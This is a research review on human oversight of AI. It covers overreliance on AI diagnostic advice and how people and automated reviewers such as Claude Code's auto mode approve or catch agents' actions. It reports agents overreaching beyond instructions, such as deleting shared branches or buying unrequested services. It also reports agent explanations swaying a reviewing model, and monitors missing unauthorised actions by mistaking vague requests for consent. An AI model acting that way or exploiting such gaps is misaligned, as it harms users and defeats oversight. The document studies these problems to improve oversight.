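A dated passage beside each claim makes checking quicker, but a hurried reader can still accept the answer without looking. Bonuses and immediate feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but clinics can rarely give such feedback. They can instead change the steps a doctor takes before accepting advice, mark advice that looks doubtful, or give the doctor a second AI to help check it.

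### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The study's 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI gave correct advice on three quarters of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

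Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
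| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. It made almost no difference to overall accuracy, so it probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that, in those cases, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 80% of the time.

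Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the average ratings differ less than this suggests. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system were not statistically significant. The stronger pattern is that participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. That could mean that people who follow an AI also tend to like it.

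The benefit also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. But only those who enjoyed it improved significantly at the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether a hospital should make doctors answer first or just make them wait. A half-minute delay is also easier to tolerate on a dozen questions than on hundreds of approval prompts.

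### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested answering first on people with medical training. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before hearing each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

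The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it fail in steps. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong in all ten cases in the last block, so accuracy there equals the share of errors the doctors caught. Doctors who saw the AI's verdict first caught 65% of these errors, and doctors who answered first caught 52%. Only six of the 48 doctors mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 out of 5, which is about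 neutral.

The doctors who answered first classified every recording themselves, and as the AI got worse, their first answers did not become significantly less accurate, but their final answers did. Because there were only two possible classifications, a wrong answer from the AI differed from a doctor's first answer only when hers was right. So every time a doctor switched to the AI's answer in the last block, she replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

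This conflicts with the 2021 result, and the two tasks suggest why. Forcing makes people think, but that helps them find an error only if they know enough to recognise it. Anyone who looked carefully at a photograph of a meal had a good chance of seeing the ingredient that the AI had missed, but a doctor who replays a faint murmur may be as unsure as before. The participants who listened to hearts rated their own skill at it at 3 out of 5 on average, nearly half had no professional experience, and the AI gave them no reasons for its verdict.

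The comparison groups differed too. People who saw the meal advice at once could copy it without studying the picture. Doctors who saw the AI's verdict first still had a recording to listen to before they answered, so they may already have been doing much of the thinking required of the other doctors.

Schlicker and colleagues point to the AI's advertised accuracy of 96%. The doctors who answered first became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no worse, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They seem to have blamed themselves when they disagreed with it. Answering first may even encourage this, because it shows doctors each time they disagree with a supposedly excellent system. The researchers consider their explanation tentative because they came up with it after seeing the data.

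Chance may explain some of the conflict. With 24 people in each group, the 95% interval for the 13-point gap in the last block, based on the spread of scores, runs from about −2 to 27. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it also suggests that any benefit in that block was probably small. The 2021 benefit is an average over three forcing designs and may not hold for answering first on its own.

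### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

A doctor who answers first might still benefit if the AI then compares its reasoning with hers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a version of GPT-4 to do this and tested it with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each analysed a written case. The AI then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis, which the clinician could discuss with it. The trial randomly assigned clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after writing their own.

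Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, a difference that could easily be chance. The second group had averaged 75% using only conventional resources, before seeing the AI's answers. Some of their 7-point gain may have come from looking at the case twice. The AI alone averaged 87%.

The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient. Clinicians scored 8.9 points higher on these when the AI went first (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Seeing a strong AI's analysis first may help because clinicians take up more of its good advice. When the AI went second, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the clinician saw its analysis. The researchers planted no errors, so the 12 falls are the trial's closest measure of harm from bad advice.

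In the second-opinion workflow, clinicians entered their own answers along with the case, so the AI's supposedly independent analysis included those answers in its input. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 cases and found that all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3% when the AI did. A doctor who starts with a wrong diagnosis may then find it on the AI's list and mistake it for independent confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by having the model analyse the case without the doctor's answer and hiding the result until she has written her own.

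The cases came from Goh's trial, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 had given doctors no clear benefit. Everett and colleagues credit their workflow for the improvement, and the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But the two trials tested different doctors, and the improvement could have come solely from the new system giving clinicians a full analysis without their having to think of the right questions.

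### Marking doubtful advice

All these methods demand the same effort on every case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, describes an attempt to direct effort to the cases that need it. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the rest also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge.

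One cue stated how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating of each recommendation. According to the registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

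Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, it added about 15 points on the three with errors. But some of the gain could have come from better use of the sound advice, and the interval is consistent with anything from a trivial effect to a large one.

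Every physician in the nudge group saw both cues, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems the more likely cause of the gain. Half the recommendations contained errors, so any stated accuracy above 50% made the advice sound better than it was, as the 96% figure did in the heart-sound trial.

### When the traffic light is wrong

A red light on a sound recommendation wastes some of a doctor's time or leads her to reject good advice. An orange or green light on a bad one is more dangerous, because it gives her a reason to stop checking. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and doctors catch 30 of them without any signal. With a traffic light, they catch 60% of the errors marked red and only 10% of the others. If the light is red for 60 errors, they catch 40 in total. If it is red for only 30, they catch 25, fewer than with no signal. At these invented rates, the light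 helps doctors catch more errors only if it is red for more than 40% of them.

Averaging can hide a correct warning from one model. Suppose ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 75%. If two models assign 100% confidence to a wrong recommendation and the third assigns it 40%, the average is 80% and the light is orange. The rule for green is strict, so wrong recommendations should rarely get a green light, but orange covers everything from mild doubt to near certainty.

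The trial probably made the signal look better than it would be in a clinic. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was judging mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, it would judge its own recommendations, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to approve that diagnosis. Adding the other two models may not help much. In a later comparison on other tasks, versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini tended to get the same questions wrong, with a correlation of 0.60 between their errors, compared with about 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. The researchers planned to compare the nudge's effect across colours, but three altered cases can provide very few examples of a misleading light. To measure the harm from misleading lights, a trial would have to deliberately put green lights on wrong recommendations.

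### AI help for the checker

*EduPanel* (2026) provides a baseline for how well people find errors when asked to look for them without an AI assistant's help. Experts reviewed the output of an AI that scores teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If they corrected every error they caught but spoiled every correct output they objected to, then by the break-even formula their review would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 81% of the time. The experts also seldom changed their own ratings after reviewing the AI's, so their checking had little effect on the final scores.

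The correlations between errors come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Sampura Research, several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI had lied or whether its plan for a robot was dangerous. Some people worked alone and others had one of two assistants. One, Claude Sonnet, offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. The other, Gemini, split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

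The researchers took the most common answer among three people for each question. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without an assistant, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% without its help to 20.6% with it. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the questions that each model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini. For Sonnet, that is roughly 56 right answers lost and 48 gained per 1,000 questions, so overall accuracy barely changed while people's answers became more like the model's.

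The losses came on the questions that the model got wrong, where an overseer's judgement is most useful. On dangerous robot plans described in detail, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and to 84.9% with Gemini, although they got better at recognising safe plans.

The 36.7% is not strictly a catch rate, because people without an assistant saw no advice to override. The researchers also sorted the questions by each model's answer when it worked alone, which sometimes differed from its suggestion as an assistant. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted. The records don't show that people were randomly assigned to work with or without an assistant, so differences between the groups may account for part of the fall. Still, with both assistants, accuracy was lower where the model was wrong and higher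 where it was right, which is what greater reliance on the model would produce.

Both assistants were supposed to prevent that. Sonnet's alternatives were meant to help people notice when its top-ranked answer was wrong. But on one set of questions about lying, when the top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so the wrong answer must have looked more convincing on its merits. Gemini was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but on a set of questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the parts, so people were again approving finished answers.

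Shi and colleagues suggest giving people the evidence without the model's verdict. They cite earlier fact-checking work by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Such an assistant would do the searching and let people reach their own conclusions.

### Effects and costs side by side

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the effects in different rows are not comparable.

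| Method | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or requesting advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | Followed 48% of the time instead of 64% | About 67% right answers instead of 72%, possibly chance | Extra steps or a 30-second wait; a more complex system |
| Answering first (Schlicker and colleagues) | 52% caught instead of 65% in the last block, possibly chance | No separate figure; accuracy also includes wrong advice in the first three blocks | Two classifications of every recording |
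| Doctor first instead of AI first (Everett and colleagues) | Not tested with planted errors | Mostly sound advice: 82% overall instead of 85%, possibly chance; 8.9 points lower on final diagnosis and next steps | About a minute more per case, possibly chance |
| Stated accuracy and traffic light (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*) | 7.6 points higher over right and wrong advice together | Included in the same figure | Two more cues to read; false reassurance if the light is wrong |
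| Three candidate answers from an AI (Shi and colleagues) | 20.6% right answers instead of 36.7% where the model was wrong | 7.3 points higher where the model was right | Several answers and their reasons to compare |
| AI splits the question into parts (Shi and colleagues) | 21.8% right answers instead of 36.2% where the model was wrong | 11.5 points higher where the model was right | Several partial answers to review or supply |

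## Experiments on approving and supervising an agent's actions

Bad advice does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent acts on its own output. Its user therefore has to catch mistakes in time, often while busy with something else. Designers have tried several ways to make this possible. These designs differ in when the user decides and what she judges.

### Five designs for one request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and she has some on her own computer and others on a server she shares with colleagues. The agent assumes she means the shared ones too and prepares a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's incident log.

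If the agent needs approval for each action, the developer first approves a harmless command that lists the branches. She then sees the text of the deletion command and has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that such prompts show commands instead of their effects on files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

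With plan approval, she reads the agent's steps before it starts: list the branches, pick the ones nobody has changed for a year, and delete them. She can correct the plan, but it may not mention the shared server.

A third design asks for confirmation only before irreversible steps. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes one such research system, for supervising agents that use a web browser. Its designers labelled each type of action in advance. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides doubtful cases such as clicking a button. Under similar rules, the developer would be prompted only once, to approve the deletion.

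With a visible trace, the agent acts without asking but shows its steps as it takes them, and the user can stop it. Deleting the branches may take only a second, so to prevent it the developer would have to notice the misunderstanding while the agent was still choosing which ones to delete.

The last design is automated review. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review. The second model compares most other actions with what the user asked for. The second model would block the deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion is hard to undo. The agent would then look for a safer way to proceed or ask the developer for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

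### One dangerous command among many prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of Claude Code's individual and team subscribers, who had until then approved actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the displayed text was different.

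Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Adding them as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

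Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it may come from differences between testers. People who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for the swap.

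If one prompt in 1,000 proposed a dangerous action (an assumed rate), a user who caught 13.6% of them would have to answer about 7,350 prompts to prevent one (1,000 ÷ 0.136). At five seconds per prompt, that would take about ten hours, and she would approve about six other dangerous actions along the way. At the 5% catch rate of the later prompts, she would have to answer 20,000. An automated check that catches 89% would prevent one dangerous action for about every 1,120 proposed actions it reviews.

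The automated check also sometimes blocks safe actions. An earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. In the example, that rate would mean four or five blocked safe actions for each dangerous one. By the break-even formula, the check would make more wrong decisions than approving everything would. But a wrong approval can be more serious, because the user might lose a database, whereas the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a wrong block. The same calculation isn't possible for the testers, because the article doesn't report how often they refused safe commands.

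### How far to believe the 13.6%

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was changing its default and was promoting auto mode in the same article as a way to get more work done. The testers also had little reason to refuse, because they were in an environment built for the study, where a command that would wipe a real database could hardly hurt anyone. Some may have recognised the danger and approved anyway. People guarding their own projects would probably refuse more often. But a developer who has approved prompts for months may pay less attention than a tester who knows that someone is watching.

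Clearly dangerous commands are also an easy test for an automated check. The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article still advises users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

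In a stress test by outside researchers, Ji and colleagues, automated permission systems also missed some unauthorised actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Yan (2026) cites the test in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The result concerns the automated check, so it doesn't show whether the testers' catch rate would be similar elsewhere, but Yan's own experiment gives some idea.

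### When the automated check asks the user

Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an automated check let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. A third group set rules before the day began for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act.

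| | Approve every action | Automated check asks the user | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved, when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated check flagged every overreaching action, but nearly half of these actions went ahead because the check only asked for approval and the testers gave it. If it had blocked all ten actions it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions that the tasks required. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed, but it sometimes asks the user for approval. If it asked after every block, and users responded as the testers did, auto mode would lose much of its 89%.

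Setting rules protected people least. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. That rate is high partly because "never" rules had already blocked actions that people would probably have refused. But this doesn't explain why the group blocked less in total, since the total includes those automatic blocks. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already made the important decision. Yan could not identify the cause. Yan also assigned some later participants only to this group, but the result was similar without them. People in all three groups felt highly in control.

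Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. Yan's experiment had only 18 prompts, each describing an action in everyday language, and more than a third of the actions overreached. Supervising was the participants' only task, while Anthropic's testers were trying to code. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, but we can't separate their effects using these two experiments.

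Not every approval in Yan's experiment was a mistake, either. In the group that had to approve or reject every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. A user may approve an unrequested action because they like the idea, but it is hard to imagine why a developer would want one of Anthropic's dangerous commands.

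### Approving the plan

A plan lets the user make one decision instead of many, while it is still easy to change course. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers studied what happened when people took part in each stage.

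Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and correct errors during execution, which could improve the results. But it didn't help them judge when to trust the outcome. He et al. suggest that this was because the plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. Taking part also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. On some tasks it made the plan worse, as the break-even formula predicts for plans that are already good. Today's agents presumably write better plans than the agents in that experiment, which would leave users with less to repair.

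A plan also can't reveal a problem that comes up later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, which lets users edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

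The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside the state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Most participants said they would rather leave the agent running and do something else, so a design that depends on someone watching at the right moment will often fail.

### Traces that speed up checking

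A user who comes back later has to rely on the trace. Participants found Magentic-UI's trace, a long list of steps with screenshots, tiring to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore built a version that added a checklist of the answer's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant steps. In their final study, twelve people judged finished answers to research questions, four with each version. Half the answers were wrong.

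When people caught an error, they did so in 230 seconds on average with the new trace and 271 with the old one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% (37 of 48 judgements) with the new trace and 72.9% (35 of 48) with the old one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either trace. The small difference in accuracy came from the correct answers, of which people rejected two with the old trace and none with the new one.

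People who missed an error were more confident with the new trace (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The study had only twelve participants, so the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain. Still, a checklist could easily raise confidence in this way. The researchers prepared this one by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

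In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits a problem that Anthropic anticipated with its automated reviewer. The company removed the agent's explanations from the reviewing model's input so that the agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the reviewing model worse at spotting unauthorised actions. A person reading a trace sees the agent's justification alongside nearly every step.

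The participants in the final study judged runs that had already ended, so the study doesn't show whether they would have pressed a stop button in time. The results of the aquarium task give little reason to expect that they would have.

### Silent errors in finished code

Programmers can test an agent's work as well as read about it, which should make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent that edited the files directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent error that passed the automatic checks in two others, and contained a visible error that failed them in the remaining two. The instructions explained that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

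Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result (39%). They readily identified the visible errors, but a comment pointed out the problem and they couldn't move on until the checks passed. The results for visible errors are therefore evidence that people respond to a warning, and the 39% is the better measure of how often they find errors without one.

People who missed a silent error were usually sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they hadn't. The time people spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had caught the error. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught it and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

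Participants did some of their own checking of the agent's code in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it could not have found the error. In one task, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

| What participants did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
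| Checked a specific requirement of the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two errors in different ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks they saw the evidence but misread it.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that people may not learn to supervise agents simply by using them. The errors varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the 39% would change with a different set of tasks.

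After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made better use of what their checks found, though they checked no more often than before. Practice may explain some of the gain. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from six people.

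### Which decisions people review well

People did best when the question was about their own wishes and they could see what was at stake. Someone who reads that the assistant is about to announce her trip in public knows whether she wants that, while a developer who reads a shell command has to work out its consequences before she can judge them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the prompts for single actions, and the same distinction may explain the gap. However, users may reject a plan because they have a better idea rather than because they have caught an error.

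People also need something definite to check. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. So careful reading of code doesn't carry over to approval prompts. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands. These findings are self-reported, and developers who inspect diffs may differ in other ways. Still, a diff gives people the actual change to check, while a command requires them to imagine its effects.

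In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous. An ambiguous instruction is a good reason to interrupt users, because only they know what they meant. Anthropic's automated check was also weakest at handling ambiguous instructions, since most of the misses the company examined came from misjudging the user's consent.

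The developer with the old branches could read in the prompt that the agent is about to delete fourteen branches from the server she shares with her colleagues, perhaps permanently. She could then answer without reading the command. But the description would have to be accurate, and a language model would probably have to write it. Yan avoided this problem in the main experiment by fixing the descriptions in advance, but separately tested a model that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences. The model's mistakes would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

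## Records of how people use deployed systems

Developers who approve an agent's actions at work risk losing their own files, and they see its prompts for months rather than an afternoon. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, far longer than any participant spent with an AI in the experiments described so far. But usage records rarely show what share of errors people catch. People also choose their own tools and settings, so a difference between two settings may reflect differences between the people who chose them. Outsiders can seldom check the findings. Anthropic acknowledges that AI developers often address their own questions in the analyses they publish, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use.

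### Approval rates in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex.

Users may well approve prompts without paying attention, but the approval rate can't prove it. If one prompt in 1,000 proposes a dangerous action, a user who approves 97% of prompts refuses about 30 in 1,000, and her approval rate is almost the same whether or not she catches the dangerous one. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Auto mode allowed 99.6% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's own sample, and that isn't evidence of inattention either. The experiment with paid testers, who refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, is better evidence.

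Users reject 39% of plans, but a plan gives them more to object to than a single step does. If users objected to 3% of steps and rejected any plan that contained such a step, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) while paying the same attention to every step.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals more than halved, perhaps because people had grown tired of the prompts, or because newer models proposed fewer bad actions. The two figures may also come from different groups of users, since the number of Claude Code users was growing fast.

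Many users have also arranged to see fewer permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all users who allow almost anything to run is either about 48% or about 24%. At some point, 62% of users had switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

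Actions that run under these permissions never produce a prompt, so the 97% doesn't include them. A standing permission may be sensible if the agent works in a sandbox, cut off from anything valuable, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of these users had a sandbox.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic studied whether auto mode prevents harm in real work by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower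 with auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions, and auto mode would have no advantage. Flagging rates could differ like this if, for example, a session was flagged whenever auto mode blocked an attempt.

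The grading may also have favoured auto mode. If the grading model, like auto mode, tended to mistake vague requests for consent, it would record the resulting harm as something the user had asked for and leave it out of the 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, so those who switched to auto mode may have been more careful, or may have had less that could be damaged.

The result agrees in direction with the experiment, in which testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, but the ratio among flagged sessions is much smaller, about 2.6 to 1. People may guard their own projects more carefully than a test environment, and real overreach is harder for an automated check to recognise than an obviously dangerous command.

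### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

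Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If users were simply becoming complacent, we would expect them to interrupt less as well, so the rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation.

A rise in interruptions is only weak evidence that users object more often. A user who is asked to approve an action can object by refusing. Once she has turned the prompts off, she can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if she objected less often overall. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 by cause. In 32%, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had got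 enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they stepped in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

Experienced users may also be unrepresentative of users in general. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 was averaging about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable would probably have stopped using it long before then. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that everyone starts with manual approval, so any change in habit has to be away from it.

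Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses) and less often to get approval before acting (11%). Such pauses help only when the model recognises that it is unsure, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

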